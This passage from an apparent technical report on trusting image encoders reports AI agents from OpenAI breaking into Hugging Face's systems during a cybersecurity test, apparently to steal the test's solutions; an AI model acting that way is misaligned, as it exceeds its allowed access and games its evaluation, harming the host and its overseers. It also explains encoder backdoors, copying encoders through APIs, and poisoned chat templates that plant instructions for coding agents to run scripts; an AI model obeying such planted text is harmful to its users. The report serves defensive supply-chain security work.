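A provider can offer remote attestation by running the encoder on a processor that keeps the program and its data in a protected area and signs a statement of what it has loaded. The statement contains a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program or the weights. The customer checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the hash with the one they expect. *Atlas* uses similar hardware to record how a supplier makes a model, rather than which model the supplier is running.

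The customer can calculate the expected hash of a published encoder from its weights and code, but with a closed encoder they can only compare hashes with their own earlier records and those of other customers. Getting the same hash every day for every customer would still rule out most silent changes.

Hardware attestation would not rule out treating customers differently if the attested program contained a rule such as "for this account, swap the embedding". Somebody has to read the code behind the hash, and the hash has to cover all the code that can alter an embedding before it reaches the customer. The customer also has to trust the chip maker and the chip's tamper resistance.

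Attestation adds relatively little computation. The processor still runs the encoder in the ordinary way, and the extra work is mainly encryption and signing.

#### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof does not depend on a trusted chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each embedding e, it then sends a proof that

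e = f_w(x) for the weights w in the commitment

The customer can verify the proof without seeing the weights w. If the provider uses other weights or swaps the embedding afterwards, it cannot produce a valid proof, as long as the underlying cryptography is secure. All customers need the same commitment, because otherwise the provider could prepare a separate one for the customer it wants to target.

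The proof is expensive to make because it has to cover the encoder's whole calculation. The largest DINOv3 divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and applies most of its 6.7 billion weights to each one, which takes about 1.3 trillion multiplications per picture. Proving a calculation takes far more work than performing it, and how much more depends on the proof system and the design of the network. If proving multiplied the cost by 1,000, a call that now costs $0.00012 would cost about $0.12, and 10,000 images a day would cost $1,200.

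Customers could save money by requesting proofs for only some images, after receiving the embeddings. If they choose the images at random, they can miss tampered embeddings. But if the provider must keep its records and prove any past answer on request, a customer can ask for a proof of the embedding behind a decision that went wrong, and the provider cannot predict which one that will be.

Attestation and proofs can show that a service used a particular encoder, but not that the encoder is free of backdoors. They are most useful for published encoders, whose weights the customer can also inspect, and against a supplier who would otherwise swap embeddings in code or change the encoder later.

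### Copying the encoder in order to inspect it

A customer who wants to search for a trigger with exact gradients could try to make a local copy of the encoder. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu and colleagues do this by sending a set of images to the API and training a new encoder f_s to reproduce the answers. The training minimises the average of

d( f(x), f_s(x) ) + λ d( f(x), f_s(A(x)) )

Here d is the ordinary distance between two vectors, A(x) is a randomly altered version of x, and λ is normally 20. The second term gives the copied encoder more to learn from without further calls by reusing f(x) as the target for A(x), since a well-trained encoder gives both versions similar embeddings.

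Liu and colleagues copied Clarifai's paid encoder using 5,000 embeddings, which cost $16 at the time. Copying three small encoders that they had trained themselves took between 2,500 and 5,250 images, and classifiers built on those copies were at least 98% as accurate as classifiers built on the originals. Copying CLIP took 113,000 images and about 54 hours on one GPU, and classifiers built on that copy were at least 93% as accurate. Fu and colleagues report that Cont-Steal, a 2023 method that uses contrastive learning, improves on these results.

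An auditor cannot tell from accuracy on ordinary pictures whether the copy has kept a backdoor, and Liu and colleagues did not set out to test that. The copy probably would not keep the backdoor, because the customer doesn't know the trigger. None of the images they send contains the trigger, so the copy is not trained to respond to it.

The best opposing evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who found that a new encoder trained on clean images to imitate a backdoored one can acquire the backdoor. Perhaps the new encoder learned from ordinary pictures to respond to bright, sharp-edged patches as the old one did, and therefore responded the same way to the white square used as the trigger. But the new encoder had the same design as the old one and was trained on part of the same data. An API customer usually knows neither the design nor the data, so a copy made through an API may well lose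 more of the backdoor.

A copy is therefore useful mainly when a scan of it finds a possible trigger. Suppose DECREE finds a small pattern that makes the copy's embeddings nearly identical. The customer can paste the pattern onto 100 ordinary photographs and send them to the service, which costs about one cent at Google's price. If the service's embeddings also become nearly identical, the customer has direct evidence that the original encoder has a trigger, but not of who put it there.

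If the scan finds nothing, the encoder may be clean or the copy may have failed to learn the backdoor. A copy cannot reveal a rule in the service's code that swaps embeddings when an image contains a trigger, because no image in the training set activates the rule. If the service uses the B4B defence, the copy would also be too poor for a scan to reveal much about the original. With B4B in place, a copy made from 100,000 ImageNet pictures supported a CIFAR10 classifier that was right only 12% of the time, compared with 68% without it.

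## Whether a downloaded encoder comes from the supplier it names

Provenance is evidence that shows who made a file and that nobody has changed it since. Someone who downloads an encoder's weights can check their provenance with a file hash, a pinned revision or a digital signature. Tests of the encoder's behaviour do not show who made it.

### Hashes, pinned revisions and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. If the largest DINOv3 stores each of its 6.7 billion weights in four bytes, the file is about 27 gigabytes, which a computer that processes 500 megabytes a second can hash in under a minute.

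A checksum that only summed the weights would miss some tampering, because an attacker could add 0.1 to one weight and subtract 0.1 from another without changing the total. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with a given hash. Trying files at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ (10⁷⁷) attempts. Making two new files that share a hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is also impractical, so a supplier cannot show an auditor one file and ship another with the same hash.

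The user also needs a trustworthy source for the hash. Someone who can replace a file on a web page can usually replace the hash posted next to it. A hash from the supplier's own site, or from the user's record of an earlier download, is safer than one from the page that offers the file.

Pinning a revision means always requesting the same version of a model. Hugging Face stores each model in a repository managed by Git, which tracks versions of files and gives each saved version, or commit, an ID computed from its contents and history. A program that requests a model only by name gets the latest version. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, recommend adding the commit's ID to the request, as in `from_pretrained("Author/ModelName", revision="abcdef1234567890")`. The program then uses the same encoder even if the supplier, or somebody who has stolen the supplier's password,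 uploads a new one. But users still rely on the hub to send the right files unless they also check the hashes.

A digital signature links a file to whoever holds a secret number called a private key. To sign a file F, the supplier computes its hash H(F) and then

s = Sign(private key, H(F))

The supplier publishes s together with a matching public key. The user hashes the file they received and runs

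Verify(public key, H(F), s)

A signature check on a downloaded encoder succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed the hash of that exact file. The user still has to know whose key it is, because an attacker can sign a doctored encoder with a key of their own.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, links signatures to accounts that people already have. As *Sentry* describes, the signer logs in through OpenID Connect, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, and Sigstore records the identity and the signature in a public log. The user then checks that the identity matches the one they expected. A supplier can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it did not make.

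| Check | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one that somebody hashed | Who made that file |
| Pinned revision | The version is the one the user chose, if the hub works properly | Whether that version was genuine |
| Signature | Somebody with the private key signed this exact file | Whether a thief used the key, and whether its owner is honest |

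### Comparing a copy with the original

A user who finds a well-known encoder in a stranger's account can download the supplier's own file and compare the hashes of the two. If the hashes match, the stranger has not changed the weights and so is not a malicious re-publisher of the kind described in *BadEncoder*. Matching hashes show this more firmly than any search for triggers could.

The match reveals nothing about the original supplier. If the supplier planted a backdoor, every faithful copy contains it too.

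Different hashes do not prove tampering. A re-publisher may have converted a pickle file to safetensors, or rounded the weights to save memory, and either would change the hash. The user can repeat the conversion on the original. If w is the original list of weights, w′ is the re-published list and c is the conversion, they should find that

c(w) = w′

for every weight. It is safer to insist on exact equality than to accept small differences, since an attacker could make deliberate changes within the tolerance. This works for simple rounding, but some compression methods also depend on sample data or software settings that the re-publisher may not have disclosed.

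Fine-tuned copies are harder to check because honest fine-tuning can change every weight. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that these models need to be signed again. The new signature comes from whoever did the fine-tuning, so the user has to trust them as well as the original supplier.

A user who can get the original encoder usually doesn't need the copy. Comparing the two is therefore most useful when the copy is already in use or came as part of a larger product.

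### How many suppliers sign their models

*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that one participant at an industry summit in September 2024 called verifying that a downloaded model came from its claimed author an open problem. Tools for this now exist. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes a model-signing standard published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signature covers the hashes of the files in a model's directory, and suppliers can sign with either Sigstore or their own keys.

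Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for signing models with Sigstore. Their conference slides describe signing as a first step that provides "a basic notion of integrity". They also propose cryptographic proofs that a particular item was or was not in a model's training data. Such proofs would provide some information about how the supplier made the model, which a signature does not. But an auditor would have to know which images to check, and a supplier who had planted poisoned images would not disclose them.

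Nvidia is the clearest example of a company that has adopted the standard, announcing in July 2025 that it signs every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue (*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, 2026). That covers only one publisher, and Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, publishers on open hubs rarely sign a whole release. If they sign only the weights, an attacker can still change the accompanying code and settings without invalidating the signature.

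Hugging Face lets users sign their commits with a key and marks a commit as verified once it has checked the signature. It also marks some organisations' accounts as verified. The account mark helps a user find the right company, but it would still be there if someone stole the company's password and uploaded a file. Both marks rely on Hugging Face's own systems, so an intruder there might be able to fake them. A user can instead get the supplier's public key from a source other than Hugging Face and check a signed commit on their own machine.

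A missing signature is a reason to suspect a file only if the named supplier normally signs its models. Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue, so an unsigned file labelled as coming from there is suspicious.

Somebody also has to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes enforcement of these checks at download as still manual. A tool from the Sigstore project, which Red Hat includes in one of its products, can verify a model before it starts on a company's servers, but only for jobs that administrators have labelled for checking.

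Some evidence suggests that open-source developers do not make such checks. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied projects that use models a security database had flagged as unsafe. The study began with 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories and looked for recurring patterns in how the code handled the models. None of the patterns included a provenance check. The projects studied may be less careful than most, and a search for recurring patterns can miss a few that do check. A company might also verify its models in a separate step that does not appear in the code.

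### A fake OpenAI repository

Most users identify an encoder's supplier by the name on the download page. Such names misled users, or could have, in several recent cases, though none of the cases described here is known to have delivered a backdoored image encoder.

In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter release (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation, and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords and other data. The function that fetched the malware was named `_verify_checksum_integrity`, which made it look like a hash check.

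The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names matching one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts.

The download figure does not show how many people the attack harmed. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files in a repository, so one program can raise the figure by requesting the same file repeatedly. People who downloaded the repository could also be harmed only if they ran the attacker's code.

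A pinned revision would not have protected people who had never used the genuine model. They would have needed to notice that the account was not OpenAI's. A signature would have helped only if they had checked the signer's identity, because the attacker could have signed the fake too.

Taking only a safetensors file would have prevented this attack, but an attacker could use the same disguise to distribute a backdoored encoder.

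### An abandoned account name

A correct name can also lead to the wrong file. Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name, such as DentalAI/toothfAIry, an example invented by Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They found that if an owner deletes their account, anyone can register its name again and upload a different model at the old address.

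When an owner deletes a model along with the account, programs that request it stop working, so their developers have a chance to notice. The danger is greater if the owner transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, and programs keep working. If an attacker registers the old account name and creates a model with the same name there, the redirect stops and those programs receive the attacker's model without interruption.

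Google's Vertex AI offered some Hugging Face models whose authors had deleted their accounts. Saraf and Balassiano registered one of the account names, uploaded their own model under the old model name and deployed it through Vertex AI. Code in the model connected back to their servers and gave them access to the container it was running in. They did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models at addresses an attacker could take over.

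The researchers carried out these takeovers themselves as demonstrations. They told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared. In September 2025, they wrote that the risk remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

An attacker could use this method without malware. If the abandoned model were an image encoder, the attacker could add a backdoor to a copy of its weights and upload the copy to the old address. With a backdoor like BadEncoder's, users' classifiers would still work on ordinary images.

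Pinning is a good defence here. The attacker's repository does not contain the old commit, and the attacker has no practical way to give different files the same ID, so the download fails instead of delivering the wrong encoder. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model and then keeping a copy in storage that the user controls.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

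An intruder in the hub's systems could change a file without changing its name or accessing the supplier's account. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its models, which it was running through a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face believes they were trying to steal the test's solutions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models. It makes a stronger claim about the company's container images and software packages, calling them "verified clean". Finding no evidence of tampering gives less assurance than checking every file, and how much it gives depends on whether the company's logs would have shown tampering.

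Hugging Face then published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The timeline's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), is more definite about models. It reports that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and affected no other public models, datasets or packages.

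The agents gained write access to some of Hugging Face's source code. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company found no unauthorised changes there, and its published packages and container images matched their expected hashes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that a finding that no altered package shipped does not mean the agents lacked write access. The hash comparison covers Hugging Face's own software, not the weights that suppliers have uploaded.

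Most of the public evidence about the models comes from Hugging Face. Outside forensic specialists helped the company, but noze observed that no independent forensic report had confirmed its account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why, but it is not an audit of the hub's files. Tampering still seems unlikely, since altering other people's models would not have helped the agents find the solutions.

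The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. Anyone who downloaded an encoder before 11 July and kept the file or its hash can compare it with the file on the hub today. If the two match, today's file contains no changes from the intrusion. New users can get the same assurance from a signature the supplier made before uploading the file, if the supplier kept the private key off the hub.

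### Counterparts for an embedding API

The intrusion has the closest counterpart among embedding APIs. Someone who broke into an API provider's servers could replace the encoder or alter its output, and customers would have no file to hash. They could compare new embeddings with ones they had stored, but would otherwise have to rely on the provider's own investigation.

Impersonating an API is harder than copying a page on a hub. Connections to APIs normally use TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, which requires the server to prove that it controls its web address. TLS therefore automatically checks that a customer who uses Google's address has reached Google's service, but it doesn't check which encoder the service runs. An impostor would have to bring the customer to a different address, perhaps with a fake software library or by posing as a reseller.

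An attacker who reuses an account name can reach API customers if the API's host fetches published encoders by name. In the Vertex AI demonstration, Google's platform fetched the researchers' model from Hugging Face and ran it. If a host fetched an image encoder this way, its customers could receive embeddings from an attacker's version without visiting Hugging Face themselves.

An API provider could also let its domain name lapse, and an attacker could register it. The attacker would then have to return embeddings that worked with the customers' existing classifiers, which would be easy if the provider had been running a published encoder but hard if the encoder was secret.

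## Who supplies the vision backbones in wide use

A user who has checked an encoder's hash or signature still has to trust whoever trained it. Most widely downloaded encoders come from a few large American companies, but the file often reaches the user through a third party, and specialised encoders can come from much smaller suppliers.

### How concentrated downloads are

Hugging Face (2026) reported in March 2026 that its 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads. In August it reported that 1.5% of the hub's 2.96 million repositories, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to a summary in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

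The figures for the least popular models are harder to reconcile. About half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads in March, compared with 85.6% in August. The hub had 2.43 million repositories in January. Even if every repository added since then had stayed below 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about 59%, so the two analyses probably counted differently.

Downloads are also concentrated among relatively few publishers. According to a community article on Hugging Face (2025), the 50 most downloaded publishers accounted for 80% of the hub's 45.4 billion recorded downloads as of October 2025. Google came first, followed by Meta, Sentence Transformers (a German university project for text embeddings), Hugging Face itself and OpenAI. Computer vision made up 21.2% of the 50 publishers' downloads.

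*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied weekly records for 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted 2.2 billion downloads, about a twentieth of the other figure. Leaving out unpopular models could not explain such a gap, so the total must depend heavily on which requests are counted.

### What counts as a download

The download count on a model's Hugging Face page covers the previous 30 days. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that it is the number of requests for certain files, such as the one that holds the model's settings. It includes HEAD requests, which ask for details such as a file's size without fetching the file. A program that already has an encoder and checks for a new version can therefore register a download every time it starts. A company that tests its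 software on a fresh machine 200 times a day could add 6,000 downloads a month.

MobileNetV3-Small, a tiny encoder for phones and similar devices, is probably an extreme case. In March 2026, Hugging Face's *timm Top-20 Fastest Models* listed 20.8 million downloads for it and 16,000 for a slightly narrower version of the same network. Some widely installed program requesting the popular version by default is a more likely explanation for this 1,300-to-1 ratio than engineers' preferences.

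Microsoft's ResNet-50 had an even higher count. In January 2025, *Computer Vision (CV)*, a list of models on the hub by the user alexrodpas, showed 264 million downloads for it. That is about 20 downloads for each of the hub's 13 million users at the end of that year, most of whom presumably did not need the model.

Download counts can also understate use, because a company may download an encoder once and run it on billions of images, and the hub does not count copies that people download from other sites. The counts show fairly well which encoders many programs request, but not how many people a backdoor would reach.

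### The most downloaded image encoders

OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP describes the encoder as a research output and puts any deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope. CLIP is nevertheless the leading general-purpose image encoder.

The counts below cover 30 days up to the month shown, all in 2026. Because the months differ, small differences in rank mean little. The rounded figures for Meta's encoders come from the pages *dinov3-vitl16-pretrain-lvd1689m* and *dinov2-giant* in the catalogue of Mixpeek, which sells image and video processing. The MobileNet figure comes from Hugging Face's *Model card for mobilenetv3_small_100.lamb_in1k*.

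| Encoder | Published by | Trained by | Family introduced | Downloads in 30 days | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | OpenAI | 2021 | 33 million (May) | Hugging Face |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | OpenAI | 2021 | 23.7 million (July) | OpenAI |
| MobileNetV3-Small | timm | timm, to Google's design | 2019 | 22.9 million (July) | Hugging Face |
| ViT-Base, fine-tuned as a classifier | Google | Google | 2020 | 3.9 million (March) | Hugging Face |
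| ViT-Base, without a classifier | Google | Google | 2020 | 2.2 million (May) | Hugging Face |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | Meta | Meta | 2025 | 700,000 (June) | Mixpeek |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION | LAION | 2021 | 398,000 (April) | Hugging Face |
| DINOv2 giant | Meta | Meta | 2023 | 152,000 (July) | Mixpeek |

LAION is a German non-profit organisation that trains open reproductions of CLIP.

The last row understates DINOv2's popularity, because most people use a smaller version. In January 2025, Hugging Face's *Dinov2* showed 9.19 million downloads for the base version and 116,000 for the giant one. Many people use Google's SigLIP, a later encoder that, like CLIP, was trained on images and captions, inside other products without ever downloading it under its own name.

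New encoders replace old ones slowly. Meta released MetaCLIP 2 in 2025, but none of the versions that Hugging Face listed in April 2026 had reached 50,000 downloads, while CLIP ViT-L/14 had 28.8 million. According to The AI Wire, none of the hub's 25 most downloaded models of any kind dates from 2026, and 13 date from 2022. One security advantage of an old file is that users can check it against a hash they recorded earlier. OpenAI last updated its CLIP ViT-L/14 repository in September 2023, so a hash recorded since then should still match today's copy.

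A detector of indecent images from Falcons.ai, a little-known publisher, had more downloads than any of these. Hugging Face showed 45.7 million in March 2026, though Falcons.ai had only about 350 followers on the hub the previous October. The detector is a complete classifier, so its users do not train their own classifier h. Its maker could train it to pass any indecent picture that contains a trigger, and would not have to guess how users will label things, as the attacker in *BadEncoder* does.

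### Who stands behind an encoder from timm

The timm library supplies some encoders trained by its own project and many more trained by other organisations. Ross Wightman created the library and still maintains it. He used to work at Hugging Face, and the version of 23 March 2026 was his first maintenance release since leaving, according to the release notes on the library's PyPI page, *PyTorch Image Models*.

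The weights are in the timm account on Hugging Face. In March 2026 the account's page, *PyTorch Image Models*, listed Wightman and at least three other people. Any of them might be able to replace a file, depending on their permissions.

Google researchers designed MobileNetV3-Small, but the timm project trained these weights on ImageNet. Hugging Face's page for an older design, MobileNet-V1, names timm's creator, Ross Wightman, as the trainer. Users of these weights are relying on timm to have trained them honestly, even if they associate the name "MobileNet" with Google.

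The timm library offers converted copies of most of the famous encoders. Its 2026 release notes include encoders from Meta, Google, the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the open-source project OpenMMLab. Outside volunteers helped add several of them.

The names of timm's models record where the weights came from. In this example from Hugging Face, the part before the dot is the design and the part after it is the training history:

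`vit_base_patch16_clip_224.laion2b_ft_in12k_in1k`

LAION trained this encoder on two billion images with captions, and someone then fine-tuned it (`ft`) on two versions of ImageNet. In other names, `openai` means that OpenAI did the first stage, and `ms` stands for Microsoft. A single file can therefore have two trainers, and either could have planted a backdoor. The name is only the publisher's description, and an attacker could upload a doctored file under the same name.

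#### Four parties behind one file

The largest DINOv3 takes this route to a timm user:

1. Meta trains the encoder and publishes it. Meta's own repositories are gated, which means that users have to request access and accept a licence first.
2. Wightman converts the weights to timm's format and uploads them. Hugging Face's *vit_7b_patch16_dinov3.lvd1689m* shows the result, a safetensors file of 26.9 gigabytes.
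3. Hugging Face stores the file and sends it to the user.
4. The timm library, which the user has installed from PyPI, chooses the file to request and builds the network around it.

A dishonest party at any of these steps could give the user a backdoored encoder. Repeating the conversion on Meta's file would expose a change made in step 2 or 3, but not a backdoor that Meta planted.

For certain encoders, timm used to download the publisher's own weights and rearrange them in memory each time it loaded them. The project has since switched to copies in its own account for OpenCLIP and Google's SigLIP, among others, as GitLink's *pytorch image models* records, and for Meta's Perception Encoder, according to Hugging Face's *timm documentation*. The copies are more convenient, but their hashes don't match the publisher's, so it is harder to check them against the original weights.

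PyPI shows no signed record of where the 3 November 2026 release of the timm library came from, though it lets developers attach one. Anyone who stole the password or access token for Ross Wightman's PyPI account could publish a version that fetches different weights. Users can protect themselves by pinning the library's version and its hash, which PyPI publishes.

Wightman also cannot vouch for everything he redistributes. He writes that Meta and Google trained several of the older encoders on proprietary datasets that he cannot access. As is normal for a re-publisher, he can promise that he converted the weights faithfully, but he knows little more than his users about how Meta or Google made them.

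### Encoders inside vision-language models

LLaVA-1.5 takes its image encoder from OpenAI, and MiniGPT-4 takes its encoder from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute. In many newer vision-language models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-V4 and Google's Gemma 4, the encoder and the language model come from the same company, although the encoder may have started from somebody else's weights. Users of these models have to trust one supplier for both parts, and probably never choose the encoder.

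Chinese suppliers matter more than counts of vision models suggest. In October 2025, Chinese publishers in the top 50 had about 4 million downloads of vision models, roughly 0.05% of the top 50's vision total. Yet Chinese models of all kinds accounted for 41% of downloads in the year before Hugging Face's spring report. The two figures cover different periods, and most of the 41% may be text-only models. But the vision figure leaves out encoders inside vision-language models, because the October ranking counts multimodal models separately.

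These encoders have also begun to appear as separate downloads. In September 2026, timm added the image encoders from Qwen3-VL, two later Qwen models, a Qwen model for driving, DeepSeek-V4, and DeepSeek-V4.1. A developer can now build a traffic-sign classifier on an encoder that Alibaba or DeepSeek trained as part of a chatbot.

Re-publishers play a large role in supplying models. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, of which Qwen itself published 54. Not all of these models can process images, and the figure counts conversions rather than downloads. Hugging Face says re-publishers steer a meaningful portion of what typical users can run. Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

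This makes the malicious re-publisher in *BadEncoder* easy to picture. The attacker would be one of many people who post compressed copies of a popular model, and users already expect those copies to differ from the original.

### Specialised encoders and their small suppliers

General-purpose encoders are trained mostly on web photographs, which include few microscope slides or satellite images. People who work with these kinds of images often want an encoder trained on them, and have fewer suppliers to choose from.

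Some of these suppliers are large. Microsoft's BiomedCLIP, for medical images, had 831,000 downloads in Hugging Face's April 2026 listing. A version of DINOv3 that Meta trained on 493 million satellite images had 14,900 downloads in the March listing.

Other suppliers are individuals. FashionCLIP, an encoder for pictures of clothes, had 2.44 million downloads in April, almost three times as many as BiomedCLIP. It comes from the personal account of Patrick John Chia, who, as of the October 2025 ranking, had published no new models since 2023. Sixteen of the 50 publishers in that ranking were individuals, and only six of those 16 had published anything new in 2025. These individuals' old models remain in use, and whoever holds the password to a dormant account can still replace its files.

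Mixpeek's *Feature Extraction Models* lists about 3,000 downloads for a pathology encoder that the medical AI company Kaiko trained but that appears under somebody else's account, 1aurent. A hospital that uses this copy relies on Kaiko for the training and on the account's owner for the file. Nothing suggests that either is dishonest, but with so few users, an altered file could go unnoticed for longer than a change to CLIP would.

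BetaEarth, a satellite-image encoder, is at the low end of the scale, with seven downloads in 30 days. According to Hugging Face's *betaearth dinov3 vitl16*, its maker trained only 2.1 million of its 304 million weights. Nearly all the rest belong to a frozen copy of Meta's DINOv3, which the program downloads separately when it runs. The training data was a public set of satellite embeddings from Google. BetaEarth's output therefore depends on Meta's weights and Google's data as well as its maker's own work.

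An attacker who supplies a specialised encoder also has less to guess about how it will be used than the attacker in *BadEncoder*. The maker of a pathology encoder, for example, can be fairly sure that some users will use it to distinguish tumours from healthy tissue. Even an encoder with few downloads can therefore pose a considerable risk to the people who depend on it.

### Companies that sell image embeddings

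Several companies have sold image embeddings from encoders of their own:

| Company | Service that embeds images | Are that encoder's weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini Embedding 2, on general release since April 2026 | No |
| Amazon | Nova Multimodal Embeddings | No |
| Cohere | Embed 4, launched in 2025 | No |
| Voyage AI, part of MongoDB | voyage-multimodal-3, launched in 2024 | No |
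| Jina AI | jina-clip-v2, launched in 2024 | Yes |
| Clarifai | A general image encoder, on sale by 2022 | No |

A company that publishes some weights may still withhold the weights of the encoder behind its API. Google publishes ViT and SigLIP but not Gemini Embedding 2. Amazon also publishes models on Hugging Face, but in the October 2025 ranking, almost all of its downloads there were for time-series forecasting models. Examining these published models would not help a customer of either company's embedding service.

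Jina is the exception in the table because a customer can download its encoder, scan it with a detector such as DECREE, and compare its embeddings with the ones the service returns. Elastic, a search-software company, announced in October 2025 that it was buying Jina, so customers who had chosen to trust Jina ended up with a different supplier.

Other services run encoders that another organization published. Microsoft's Azure AI catalogue includes Meta's DINOv2 under the name *Facebook-DinoV2-Image-Embeddings-ViT-Base*. Mixpeek's managed image service runs a SigLIP encoder from Google. Mixpeek tells its customers this, so they can run a reference copy.

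Opper, which gives customers access to many providers' models with one key, offers OpenAI's smaller CLIP. Opper's *clip-ViT-B-32* lists the American hosting company DeepInfra as the provider. A customer's image therefore goes through Opper to DeepInfra, and the embedding comes back the same way. Either company could alter the embedding, and a comparison with a reference copy would not show which one had.

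Opper's page also states that DeepInfra logs nothing. That protects customers' privacy, but it would leave DeepInfra with no record to examine after a suspicious decision.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

In September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main model hub, for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the hub had more than 3 million models and 18 million users.

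Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not gone through. In October, Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) said the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use the hub to hurt rivals. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. Huang had left his post at Nvidia on 12 November and returned on 1 December, but Hugging Face's chief executive said the changes at Nvidia had not stopped the plan.

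Nvidia has promised to keep the hub open to every model builder and not to require its own chips. Those promises address competition, which the Justice Department is also asking about, but not the integrity of the files. Huang wrote that Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety but gave no details. One obvious step would be for Nvidia to sign the models it publishes on Hugging Face, as it already does in its own catalogue.

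The sale would make a major supplier the owner of the hub. Huang describes Nvidia as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models. The hub's current owner is also a supplier. Hugging Face was the fourth most downloaded publisher on its own hub in October 2025, and more than half of those downloads were from the timm account. But Nvidia has far more commercial rivals among the other publishers, and after the sale it would control the servers that deliver their encoders. Users could still detect any changes to the files with hashes they recorded before the sale or signatures that suppliers made off the hub.

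## How plausible a malicious supplier is, premise by premise

The case for treating malicious encoder suppliers as a practical threat rests on six premises:

1. Users adopt encoders from sources they have no reason to trust.
2. Some supplier whose encoders reach many users would want to plant a backdoor.
3. That supplier can guess well enough what users will build on the encoder.
4. Somebody can present images with the trigger to the finished system and gain by it.
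5. The tampering stays hidden.
6. No easier attack would serve the attacker as well.

Each of the six premises is true of some supplier, but the argument needs one supplier for whom all of them are true. A famous laboratory has many users but also a lot to lose, while an unknown uploader may have few users and nothing to lose.

### The record of attacks on model hubs

The attackers that security researchers caught on Hugging Face in 2026 mostly used model repositories to deliver ordinary malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. Düzgün was looking for harmful instructions and hidden programs in language models, and found five malicious repositories with 2,428 downloads in total.

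The attackers exploited the chat template, a small script that adds text to a conversation before the language model reads it. An account named Mir2k attached a Windows program to the end of two model files, in a part that model-loading software does not read. Its template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command, and pasting that command into PowerShell started the hidden program. An account named timdedid published the other three models. If the user typed "What is", their template inserted a fake instruction for a coding agent to download and run a script.

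The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is probably too high. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and loading the files did no harm by itself. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program but not the command that starts it.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an identical copy of one file was still available that day on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads.

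Neither trick suits an image encoder. Image encoders don't use chat templates, and software that loads safetensors files rejects any file with extra data at the end.

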